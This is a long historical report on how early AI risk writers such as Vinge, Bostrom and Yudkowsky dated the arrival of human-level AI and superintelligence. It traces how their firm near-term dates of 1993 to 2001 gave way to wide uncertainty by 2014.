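# How early AI risk thinkers moved from near dates to wide uncertainty about when AI would arrive, 1993 to 2014

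## The people, the event they were dating, and the forms a forecast can take

An AI timeline is an estimate of when machines will match or surpass human intelligence. These estimates matter to people who work on AI risk, the study of how such machines might harm humanity and how to guard against that harm, because the arrival date determines how long they have to prepare. The subject took shape in the 1990s, much of it on internet mailing lists, and its founders named years freely. Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Between 2012 and 2014, members of the same circle were publishing ranges about a century wide or declining to name a date.

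### The circle

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Most of his early readers discussed here were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and many of them met on the Extropians mailing list. Nick Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher who would later direct the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, wrote a *FAQ* (1998) on superintelligence, which went out to the list in August. A month later Eliezer Yudkowsky, an 18-year-old American, used the list to announce *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), a half-finished design document.

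Yudkowsky soon had mailing lists of his own. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Singularitarian list opened in March 1999 and SL4 (for "Shock Level Four") in February 2000. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, so it began as a group that intended to build the technology whose arrival it was forecasting. In 2013 it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and this report calls it MIRI from here on.

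The other figures were each connected to MIRI or FHI. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015, and Anna Salamon, a researcher there, wrote with him about the evidence for an intelligence explosion. Anders Sandberg, who commented on Bostrom's early work, and Stuart Armstrong, who assessed old AI predictions, were at FHI. Carl Shulman contributed to the 2008 argument that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky's opponent in that debate, Robin Hanson, was an economist at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI.

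These people read each other's drafts and wrote papers together across the two institutes. So when MIRI and FHI said similar things about timing in 2013, their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have been if the two groups had never met.

### Which event?

Human-level AI means a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as a typical human. Some authors write AGI (artificial general intelligence), strong AI or HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) for roughly the same thing. "Roughly" hides a lot. Muehlhauser, in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), collected four tests for it, in what he took to be rising order of difficulty:

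- A program fools half the judges in a thirty-minute open conversation that includes sound and pictures, which was his reading of the $100,000 Loebner Prize.
- A robot walks into an unfamiliar American house and works out how to make coffee.
- A robot enrols at a university, attends classes as humans do and earns a degree.
- Machines become able to do economically important jobs, whether or not anyone actually hands the jobs over.

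Muehlhauser leaned towards the employment test, which he took from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson. If his ordering is right, a single view of technical progress yields four dates, one for each test, so a forecast of "AGI by 2040" is ambiguous unless the forecaster names the test. A forecast can also be ambiguous about cost. *Human-Level AI* (2014), by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, asks whether a machine that matches a human should count if it costs ten billion dollars a year, or only if it costs about as much as a human.

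Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, excluded companies and the scientific community from the term because they are not intellects and can't do many things that one brain can, such as hold a real-time conversation. He also described a weak form, a mind with ordinary human abilities that runs much faster. This form could follow human-level AI without any new ideas, since if hardware speed doubles every eighteen months, the same program thinks eight times as fast after four and a half years. It may not deserve to be called superintelligence, though. Vinge doubted that speed alone amounts to much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight.

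The British mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which could design still better ones. This process might lead from human-level AI to superintelligence, quickly or slowly, or it might fail to start. A seed AI is meant to start the process from below human level. Yudkowsky, who told the Extropians list in 1999 that he had coined the term, defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. Each improved version redesigns itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new hardware. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) expected a successful project to begin with a primitive general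 intelligence and grow a complex one.

On a given path, a working seed AI therefore comes before human-level AI, which comes no later than superintelligence. People disagree about how much time separates these events. Bostrom, answering the question in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), described one scenario in which a seed AI reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours, but allowed that the transition might be gradual. J. S. Hall pointed out that human-level AI does not logically imply superintelligence. Humans might build their equal, and that equal might build another, without either being capable of unlimited improvement.

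In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, separately, that if it came, there was a good chance vastly superhuman AI would follow. These two events can have different probabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2100, and a 60% chance that, if it does come by then, superintelligence will too. The chance of superintelligence by 2100 is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. This person could say "probably this century" about human-level AI and "probably not this century" about superintelligence.

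The older word "Singularity" makes forecasts even harder to compare. Yudkowsky divided the people who used it into three schools, according to LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. For Ray Kurzweil, it meant the outcome of accelerating technological change; for Vinge, the point past which humans can no longer predict events; and for those who followed Good, the intelligence explosion. Vinge's Singularity did not require AI. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, including large computer networks, close links between humans and computers, and biological enhancement, and he thought that amplifying human minds was very likely easier than building artificial ones. His range of 2005 to 2030 applies to whichever route succeeds first, so someone who agreed with him about everything could still give a later date for AI alone.

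### What kind of claim?

Timing claims come in six forms, which differ in what they commit the speaker to. The examples in the table are from an imaginary forecaster in 2000 talking about human-level AI.

| Form | Invented example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target date | "We aim to finish it by 2012." | The end of 2012 with no finished machine shows that the plan failed. It leaves open when the speaker really expected success. |
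| Single expected year | "It will arrive in 2025." | Arrival in any other year, on a strict reading. Most speakers intend some margin and do not state it. |
| Range without probabilities | "It will come between 2015 and 2040." | Arrival before 2015, or no arrival by the end of 2040. |
| Timing distribution | "10% by 2020, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2120." | No single outcome. Arrival in 2018 or 2130 would count against it, and a poor record over many such forecasts would count for more. |
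| Pair of bounds | "Nobody should be 80% sure that it is under 20 years away, or 80% sure that it is over 80 years away." | A sound argument for being that sure of either. The arrival date cannot settle it. |
| Refusal | "It will probably happen some day, and I won't say when." | No arrival date. Proof that such a machine is impossible would defeat the first half, and a reliable way of dating it would undercut the second. |

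Target dates are the easiest form of forecast to misread. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (who was at MIRI) distinguish plans from timeline predictions because a plan is a conditional claim that it will work if someone carries it out. A builder can aim for 2012 while privately seeing only a one in ten chance of meeting that date, and an institute that is raising money and recruiting programmers has reasons to talk about the target.

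The timing distribution in the table gives the most information, and it illustrates three terms used below. Its median is 2045, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. Its 80% range is 2020 to 2120, with 10% of the probability before that span and 10% after it. It also has a long tail. The 40% of probability just before the median covers 25 years, while the 40% just after it covers 75, and the last 10% is for later dates or never. Medians are more useful than averages here because a forecaster who puts even 1% on "never" has no average arrival date, but still has a median.

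A pair of bounds looks like a loose distribution but gives less information. The example in the table fits a forecaster who gives 50% within ten years and 75% within twenty. It fits equally well one who gives only 25% within eighty years and reaches 50% after 150 years, though the two medians are 140 years apart. MIRI published a real pair in 2013, with the threshold at 70%. That statement does not contain a best guess, and the midpoint between the two bounds does not supply one.

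People also decline to give a date for different reasons. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American AI society, told an interviewer that he could not answer the question because he did not accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* quotes him and two other AI scientists who objected in similar terms. They were objecting to the event itself, whereas a timing agnostic accepts the event and thinks it likely but still declines to date it. Later refusals from this circle could be of either kind, so each needs to be checked.

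An argument for a date is weaker than any of these claims except an outright refusal to give one. In his 1998 abstract, Bostrom outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He explained in a 2008 postscript that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that his own probability was below one half.

Comparing old forecasts requires converting these different forms into one format, and the conversion changes the dates. Armstrong reduced each prediction in a collection of 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint wherever the author gave a range. He had to decide case by case whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. Vinge's abstract uses that phrase. It gives 2023 if read as an end date and 2008 if read as a range starting in 1993, a difference of fifteen years. The midpoint of the explicit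 range in his text is 2017.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* re-coded the collection by the date when each statement implied that AI was more likely than not, partly because the midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. The new rule can also distort forecasts, since it records someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 as predicting it for 3000.

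### What could have changed

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2015, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2035. By 2012 the same forecaster sounds much less definite. At least three things could explain the change.

The width may have grown while the centre stayed the same, giving dates such as 2015, 2025 and 2110. Or the centre may have moved while the width stayed at twenty years, giving 2040, 2050 and 2060. Or the forecaster may still believe what they believed in 2000 but have stopped saying so in public. These changes need different explanations. Discovering that the brain takes more computing power than expected would move the centre later, while reading about experts' poor forecasting record should mainly add width. Embarrassment over a missed date could lead a forecaster to stop giving dates without changing their beliefs. The shift from the 1990s to 2014 may include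 all three changes, in different people and in different years.

One can measure the centre of a forecast as a calendar year or as a number of years from the present. Someone who says "25 years away" in 1998 and again in 2013 has moved the expected date from 2023 to 2038, though the distance is still 25 years.

Yudkowsky was MIRI's best-known early voice on timing, but Muehlhauser wrote its 2013 statement. Comparing the two shows a change in what the institute published, and it takes more evidence to show that anyone changed their mind. Similarly, a change in the form of one author's forecasts doesn't by itself show a change in belief. A person who wrote "2025" in 2000 and a full distribution centred on 2025 in 2012 may have become less certain, or may have been reporting for the first time an uncertainty they had all along. Only probabilities the person recorded at the earlier date could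 distinguish these cases, and few people in this circle wrote any down in the 1990s.

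## How the dates of 1993 to 2001 were arrived at

### Two projections from computer hardware

Vinge based his range of 2005 to 2030 mainly on the remarkably steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous several decades. Most of the routes to superhuman intelligence that he listed depended on better hardware, so he expected one of them to succeed within thirty years. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. The end date of a prediction like "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it, so Vinge named calendar years to avoid that ambiguity.

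Vinge's essay contains no calculation that yields either year. The closest it comes is his account of a workshop that the company Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where participants disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain's raw power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's range, though he does not say that he based his range on it. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion.

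If computers double in speed every eighteen months, they gain a factor of a thousand in about fifteen years and a factor of ten billion in about fifty. The larger gap would then close around 2042, but Vinge did not give a later date for that reason. He thought that if the gap was that wide, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvements, and the Singularity might never happen. It might also never happen if critics such as Roger Penrose and John Searle were right that machines could not think. Vinge would be surprised if the Singularity arrived after 2030, but he took seriously the possibility, which his range leaves out, that it would never arrive.

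Vinge also expected software to lag behind hardware. Writing it would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If Moravec's estimate of forty years was right, that would be after 2030. Vinge could still keep his range because he also considered routes other than AI, and thought that amplifying human minds was easier.

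Vinge gave no probability, so it is hard to tell how surprised he would have been by a date outside his range. I. J. Good, in a passage Vinge quotes, had at least called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. Vinge remarks that he would feel more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. Taken literally, that puts his central expectation around 2013, but the remark is an aside and twenty is a round number.

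Bostrom's 1998 argument added a separate step for software. According to a summary in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, he combined estimates of the brain's processing power with Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) to place human-level hardware somewhere between 2004 and 2024. For the software, he argued that scientists could understand the basic principles of biological brains well enough within about fifteen years, or by about 2013. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Even on the latest of these dates, the hardware and the understanding of the brain would both be in place by 2024, nine years before the end of the first third of the century. The conclusion that superintelligence would arrive by then depends on every one of these premises, and Bostrom later explained that he thought it less likely than not.

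### A deadline set by nanotechnology

Yudkowsky gave more dates than either of them, and they were of several kinds. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he was still revising in 2000, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed that a project to build a seed AI should aim to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. This was his estimate of the deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, and he noted that it was "not the most likely date". He most feared nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. He expected powerful organisations to rush its military uses, and thought a war fought with it could easily wipe out humanity.

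In the document's Appendix A, he explains how he got from that fear to a year. For each technology he estimated what he called CRNS ("Current Rate No Singularity") time, the year it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace, nobody intervened, and no other technology on his list arrived first and sped it up.

For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky started from a prediction by Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, whom *Wired* had quoted in 1995 as expecting it in 2015. After weighing other experts' guesses and progress since 1995, Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and a 50% chance by 2012. He then moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, at 2040.

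On these numbers, nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI if nobody intervened, and he expected nanotechnological weapons to then destroy the world. To prevent this, AI had to arrive at least ten years early. He thought this was plausible because AI was comparatively easy to invest in and accelerate. He ruled out uploading because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and much harder to speed up. He therefore based his 2010 target for AI on his forecast for nanotechnology, and used his AI forecast only to work out how much faster the work would have to go.

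The same numbers may explain why he preferred 2005. If nanotechnology had a 50% chance of arriving by 2010, a team that finished its AI in 2010 would have only an even chance of finishing first. On his earlier curve, nanotechnology had roughly a one in six chance of arriving before 2007, assuming the probability outside his 65% span splits evenly between the two sides. A team that finished in 2005 would therefore have been much more likely to finish before nanotechnology arrived.

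Yudkowsky called these figures best guesses and put off explaining where most of them came from. He wrote that choosing between actions only required getting the relative quantities right to within an order of magnitude, and that he had never used the formal arithmetic. He also thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly. The project could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

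In a passage on funding he said that people should express beliefs in "curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties". He had given two ranges and a median for nanotechnology, which he wanted AI to precede, but his list gives only a single year for AI. So at least one person in the circle was already writing down timing distributions around 2000.

Yudkowsky sometimes gave more precise dates for what he hoped would happen than for what he predicted. In *The next 100 months*, a mailing-list message from October 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a "hoped-for timeline" in which the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, borrows the planet's spare computing power for a day and starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008. By nine in the morning, US Eastern time, the AI is rewriting itself wholesale, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity happens across the planet. He closed by saying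 that this was how "we ought to run things", but someone who searched the archive for his predicted date could easily mistake 2008 for it.

In a 2001 version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he wrote that he did not "project" a date but had a "target date" instead. He would have liked the Singularity to occur in 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of bringing it about through AI if someone gave him $100 million a year. He added that the Singularity Institute would like to finish in about 2008. The sums in *The Plan to Singularity* had been far smaller, at about $100,000 to start the project and $300,000 to be sure it could survive for at least three years.

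### How the target became a forecast

Despite that disclaimer, Yudkowsky did forecast in 2001, and the years he expected were close to those he had been aiming for. That January a correspondent, Jim Fehlinger, teased him that his date for the Singularity kept getting earlier. Fehlinger remembered it moving from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) accepted that the date had shifted and gave four reasons.

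The main one was that he believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself, on a Beowulf network (a cluster of ordinary linked computers). Before that, he had pictured the whole human race pooling its computing power for the job. After founding the institute, he had also attached a note to *The Plan to Singularity* declaring much of it obsolete. He now thought a private research team might do what he had expected to need an entire AI industry, and he kept the old plan as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he thought.

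Yudkowsky had also lowered his estimate of the computing power that human-level intelligence requires. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he argued that the brain uses its huge number of them mostly to do at once what a faster machine could do in sequence. He pointed out that even a spreadsheet would need massive parallel power if it ran on a 200-hertz processor. This argument cut his estimate by three or four orders of magnitude. If hardware doubles in power every eighteen months, it takes fifteen to twenty years to improve by that much, which is about as far as he moved his date, from 2025 to 2008. He did not do this calculation himself, and he ranked the lower estimate below his new design as a reason for the earlier date.

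His third reason was that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the Singularity idea.

The last reason is that Yudkowsky had changed his question. He had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to think that he would ever collect Social Security, the American state pension, and had begun to ask how soon he had to act if he wanted to do something before the Singularity. The first question depends on whether the Singularity will come within several decades, and the second on how early it might come. The same probabilities could give answers decades apart, so part of the shift from 2035 to 2008 may be a change in which part of the range he was quoting.

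Over the following year he repeated the new forecast in several forms. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he guessed that the final stage of seed AI would go critical between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", as quoted in the archive Boys Who Cried AI. The archive took the quotation from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an EA Forum post whose author says it deliberately selects Yudkowsky's poor predictions.

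In October a list member, Dan Clemmensen, summed up Yudkowsky's position as 2008. Yudkowsky (2001) corrected him in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, describing himself as "quantitative and probabilistic" and his estimate as a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. That could mean less than a 5% chance of arrival before 2005 and less than 5% after 2020, which leaves more than 90% for the fifteen years between. It could also mean that no single year at either edge had as much as 5%, in which case a good deal of probability might remain for the 2020s. His other statements favour the first reading. He had told Fehlinger in January that the range went up to 2020, and that 2025 was so far beyond the expected date that Fehlinger could rely on the Singularity having happened by then.

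Yudkowsky attached two conditions to the curve. World events had to go on more or less as usual, without a nuclear war, and the Singularity Institute had to exist. The second condition may explain why the *Plan* gave 2020 for AI and the October message gave around 2009. The 2020 date assumed that nobody intervened, while the later estimate included the institute's intervention. If he still believed in 2020 for a world without the institute, he was crediting an organisation little more than a year old with bringing AI forward by about a decade. But he had also come to think the problem was easier, and he didn't separate the two effects in anything he wrote at the time. The target year that he had once called "not the most likely date" was now at the peak of his curve.

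### A range widened by hand

Yudkowsky (2002) again gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely, in *Re: When Singularity?* that January. Later discussions attribute to him an undated remark that uses the same two ranges and explains the wider one. According to the remark, he would have said 2005 to 2020 "a few years back", having taken his "real guess" of 2008 to 2015 and moved the dates outward until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to fall before or after them. The matching ranges are good evidence that the remark is his. Its exact year is unknown, but the wording places it some years after the forecasts it describes.

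By this method he added three years at the early end and five at the late end, widening the range from seven years to fifteen. So in 2001 and 2002 he was already allowing for error and treating his first guess as too narrow to publish alone. But the outer dates depended on the inner ones, because he started from his own picture of how the project would go and widened the range until the dates at each end felt unlikely. The wider range therefore could not account for anything that would have shifted all the dates by thirty years, such as a mistake about how hard seed AI was.

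### How the ranges became single years

People tended to reduce even these ranges to single years when they repeated them. The man who prompted Yudkowsky's 2002 message had come to believe that Yudkowsky predicted a Singularity in 2006, which Yudkowsky could not recall doing. That date was Clemmensen's, who in October 2001 had given 2006 as his own date and 2008 as Yudkowsky's in the same sentence.

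The best-known case is the technology writer Kevin Kelly's list in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). With a researcher's help, he gathered every prediction of the Singularity he could find and charted them against the predictors' dates of birth, because he suspected that people place such events within their own lifetimes. For the chart, he had to give each person a single year, and he put Bostrom at 2004 and Yudkowsky at 2005.

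Kelly's list gave 2005 for Yudkowsky and 2004 for Bostrom, but neither man had predicted the year listed for him. Critics of the list complained that 2005 was the low end of Yudkowsky's range, and compared using it to hearing that between 100 and 500 people attended an event and reporting that 100 did. The date could equally have come from *Staring into the Singularity*, which had a target of 2005. The critics said that Bostrom spread his probability broadly over the twenty-first century and left much of it for later. Kelly gave few usable references, but he probably took 2004 from Bostrom's 1998 argument, which allowed for human-level hardware from that year. The critics had a similar complaint about the date of 2070 for Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who had said elsewhere that AI would most likely take between 5 and 500 years.

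Other compilers pick a different point. Boys Who Cried AI lists Bostrom's 1998 paper under 2033, the end of the period he gave, so the two collections' dates for him differ by 29 years. It lists Yudkowsky's 2001 guess as 2010. Someone who knew these forecasts only from such lists would conclude that the forecasters had been sure of particular years.

### Were these confident dates?

Yudkowsky fits this description best. In 2001 he probably gave the Singularity a more than 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2020, and he told Fehlinger that he could count on it having happened by 2025. In July 2001 another list member's post, *Re: life extension advocacy plans*, called 2030 "too far out" to deserve any real probability and said that an unexpected setback would delay the Singularity only until 2020.

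The case for calling Vinge confident is weaker. He staked his reputation on 2030, but his range was 25 years wide, and he described in some detail how the event he predicted might never happen. Bostrom can't be called confident at all, although the 1998 abstract gave readers little sign of that.

"Dates" is misleading for all three if it means single years, because the single years in the record are mostly targets, hopes or other people's shorthand. Vinge and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon the Singularity might come and how it would happen, but both were confident that they would see it by 2030 if it was coming at all.

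Some of their contemporaries gave later dates. In the October 2001 discussion Clemmensen put most "mainstream" projections between 2020 and 2050, and another member, Spike Jones, expected to wait about fifty years. Eugene Leitl joked that anyone who predicted 2040 or 2050 could escape embarrassment by moving into an old people's home or a cryonics flask. Yudkowsky called this a very important point, since some people couldn't bear the thought of looking foolish. He evidently suspected that forecasters chose at least some of the later dates to protect themselves.

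A few people on the lists already doubted that anyone should name a date. In October 2000 one member wrote in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* that AI researchers had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with over-confident estimates and that it was foolish to assert that the Singularity would happen before a given time. He said it might come by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow. Another member found this too harsh and said that one could surely assign probabilities, with a peak slightly after 2020 and arrival well before 2520. The sceptic agreed, explaining that he had chosen 2520 and tomorrow as extreme guesses on either side of 2020 and that either would surprise him.

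## How the early dates were revised or withdrawn

The simplest explanation for the change is that the predicted years passed without superintelligence, and the forecasters learned to be more careful. If so, they should have revised or withdrawn each date around the time it passed, or soon after.

| Date named | What it was | When its author backed away | Time it still had to run |
|---|---|---|---|
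| 2005 or 2010 | Yudkowsky's target for a finished seed AI | Late 2002, by his own account in 2008 | Over two years, or over seven |
| 2008 to 2010, within a range of 2005 to 2020 | Yudkowsky's forecast of 2001 | No dated withdrawal. He repeated the range in January 2002 and later disowned his writing from 2001 and earlier. | Unknown |
| 2012 | Bostrom's guess at when scientists would understand brains well enough to copy their principles | No explicit withdrawal | Not applicable |
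| 2033 | The end of the period in Bostrom's abstract | March 2008 | Over 25 years |

Where the timing is known, the author backed away from the forecast years before its date arrived. Vinge's range ran to 2030, so in 2014 the latest dates in all three forecasts were still in the future. The dates that had passed were Yudkowsky's targets and the years he had thought most likely.

### What Yudkowsky disowned

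After July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* saying that much of it had become obsolete, but he left its target of 2010, or preferably 2005, in the text and did not list it among the obsolete parts. The parts he listed were the proposal to start an AI industry, the open-source method, the instructions for founding an institute, and the sequence of technologies leading to a seed AI, which he had cut to three stages. He was revising the plan because seed AI now looked easier to him, and within months he was forecasting 2008.

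He disowned far more in a later statement on his personal website. He told readers to assume that anything from 2001 or earlier was by "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The disowned work includes the target dates and the forecasts of 2001. His January 2002 message, which gave a range of 2005 to 2020, falls in the doubtful period. The statement is undated, but he can hardly have written it before late 2003, so the 2005 target may or may not have passed when he wrote it. He was also disowning his early ethics and AI designs, and he gave no sign that the dates in particular embarrassed him.

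### Stopping in 2002

He gave his reasons in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he recalled how he had once argued for building AI whatever the ethical problems. He had thought that a superintelligence would discover whatever is truly valuable, and that if nothing is, the world would lose nothing of value even if the machine killed everyone. This argument left him little reason to delay, and the threat of nanotechnology gave him a reason to hurry. A target date fit this plan because the builders needed to know how fast to work to finish before that threat arrived.

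Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the end of this way of thinking to late 2002. Looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, he concluded that if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have led to disaster. He decided he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to build the AI. He found this hard, partly because people in the field lose status when they admit they aren't ready to write code. He also suspected that his younger self had flinched from slowing down on the way to the Singularity.

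He was horrified by the thought of what would have happened if he had met a target date, and he does not mention missing one in the post.

After 2002 Yudkowsky followed a different rule, which was not to proceed until he positively knew that the ground was safe. He could no longer estimate even roughly how long that would take, because part of the task was to find out what the problem was, so a target date no longer served a purpose. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he offered neither a new target nor a forecast of when somebody else might succeed.

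Concern for safety alone had not been enough to remove the dates. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to design a benevolent AI and also gave his forecast of 2005 to 2020. He explained in 2008 that he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration without believing, emotionally, that he could fail at it, much as a teenager who skips the seat belt doesn't really believe in the accident. He kept the schedule while he thought of safety as a set of features his team could build in time, and dropped it when he decided that he did not know how to build them.

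In the comments on the 2008 post, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected that a person in this position had reason to care more about dates, because a careful project is useless if a careless one finishes first. He thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose. On Legg's view, the careful group still had a deadline, now set by other AI projects rather than by nanotechnology, as it had been in 1999.

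Yudkowsky replied that you cannot see what the problem requires until you stop looking at your rivals and "the ticking clock", though he allowed that in theory a person should be able to look at both. In the same thread, Carl Shulman called the argument from reckless rivals "not wrong" but said it misleads people who apply it in a biased way. Yudkowsky's reply gives a practical reason not to think about dates while working, and that reason would apply even to someone who knew the date exactly. So his silence about dates after 2002 is poor evidence that he had become less certain.

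Yudkowsky still seemed to think time was short. Another commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which he said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and had ideas to offer if anyone would pay at least $100 million a year to get started. He added that nobody was giving such projects enough attention, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking." The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his change of mind, but he must have written it around that time. He had not given up on building AI. In *So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer*, written by 2005, he expected a newer theory to save time and perhaps allow a smaller team, provided its members were brilliant.

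All this depends on what he remembered in 2008 about an event six years earlier, and by then he had some motive to leave out a missed target. But his earliest target was 2005, so even if his memory was off by two years, he stopped before any of his target dates passed.

He may also have dropped the 2010 target because he came to expect nanotechnological weapons later, which would have removed the need to finish by then. Nobody seems to know when he changed his mind about the weapons, so it is hard to say how much this contributed.

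### Bostrom's four postscripts

Bostrom kept *How Long Before Superintelligence?* on his website and added four dated postscripts, but left the argument in place. His hardware dates rested on two estimates of the computing power needed. If programmers could imitate whole groups of neurons efficiently, as Moravec's work on the retina suggested, a machine would need about 10¹⁴ operations a second, and Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach that speed between 2004 and 2008. If they had to simulate every neuron separately, it would need about 10¹⁷, which he expected between 2015 and 2024.

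Bostrom changed none of his dates in the first postscript (October 1998). He reported that the US Department of Energy had ordered a computer capable of 10¹³ operations a second for delivery in 2000, which was in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead of it. He also welcomed a new way of stacking chips that would allow more connections between them.

In the second postscript (August 2000), he said he thought hardware was progressing somewhat faster than expected, and noted that software progress was harder to measure. IBM was planning Blue Gene, a machine capable of over 10¹⁵ operations a second, for around 2005. Because its power would come from using many processors at once, he proposed measuring progress by how much computing a fixed sum such as $100 million could buy. If anything, this postscript strengthened his case for an early date.

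By the third (October 2005), the first of his dates had arrived, and he had been right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which was more than Moravec's estimate for the brain but only about a quarter of what he had expected of Blue Gene back in 2000. But he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

He also described Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate a small column of brain tissue in great detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, some two hundred times his original upper estimate and the most demanding figure he had added in eight years. He did not calculate a date from this number, but starting from the 2005 record, his doubling times imply that hardware would reach it between roughly 2022 and 2030, before his original period ended in 2033.

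Bostrom gave a probability only in the fourth postscript (March 2008), where he explained his use of the word "case" and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He added that it was very uncertain whether and when superintelligence would arrive, and that people should still take the possibility of an early arrival seriously. Interest in AGI research had grown, but he saw no major breakthrough yet.

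The careful wording was already in the December 1997 version of the paper, which promised to "outline the case for believing" (Bostrom 1997). Bostrom was also less sure of the software than of the hardware. In the revised paper he thought the necessary hardware would likely exist within the first quarter of the century, but called it only "not implausible" that scientists would understand the brain's principles in time. In both versions he called his fifteen-year estimate for reaching that understanding a wild guess. With invented figures of 80% for the hardware and 50% for the software, the chance of both would be 40% if the two were independent.

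He had also warned in 1997 that Moore's law would be of little use for predictions beyond about 2012, and that anyone looking further ahead would have to accept a wider range of dates. All of this fits his later explanation, but he recorded no probability at the time. He gave the figure below 50% in 2008, and his estimate in 1997 may have been higher.

The postscript kept most of the forecast. It did not replace 2033 with a later year, and "less than 50%" could mean 45% or 5%. If he had lowered his estimate since 1997, the most likely of the reasons he gives is the lack of a breakthrough, which resembles a missed date but is weaker evidence against the forecast. His guess for when the brain would be understood, 2012, was still four years away. But someone who expects a discovery by 2012 and sees no sign of it by 2008 has some reason to lower the odds.

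### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who had earlier criticised the standard arguments for AI risk, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. By then Yudkowsky was arguing publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that readers should defer to him no more than to any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time, and used the early dates as evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement.

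Two of Garfinkel's examples date from around 2000, when Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and destroy the world, and forecast that his own small team would probably build a transhuman AI by then. Garfinkel thought the AI forecast not only got the year wrong but also showed that Yudkowsky could be very confident about an unsuccessful approach to AI and tended to overrate his own insights. He cited the institute's plan for Flare, a new programming language that its promoters in 2001 expected to solve problems no other language realistically could.

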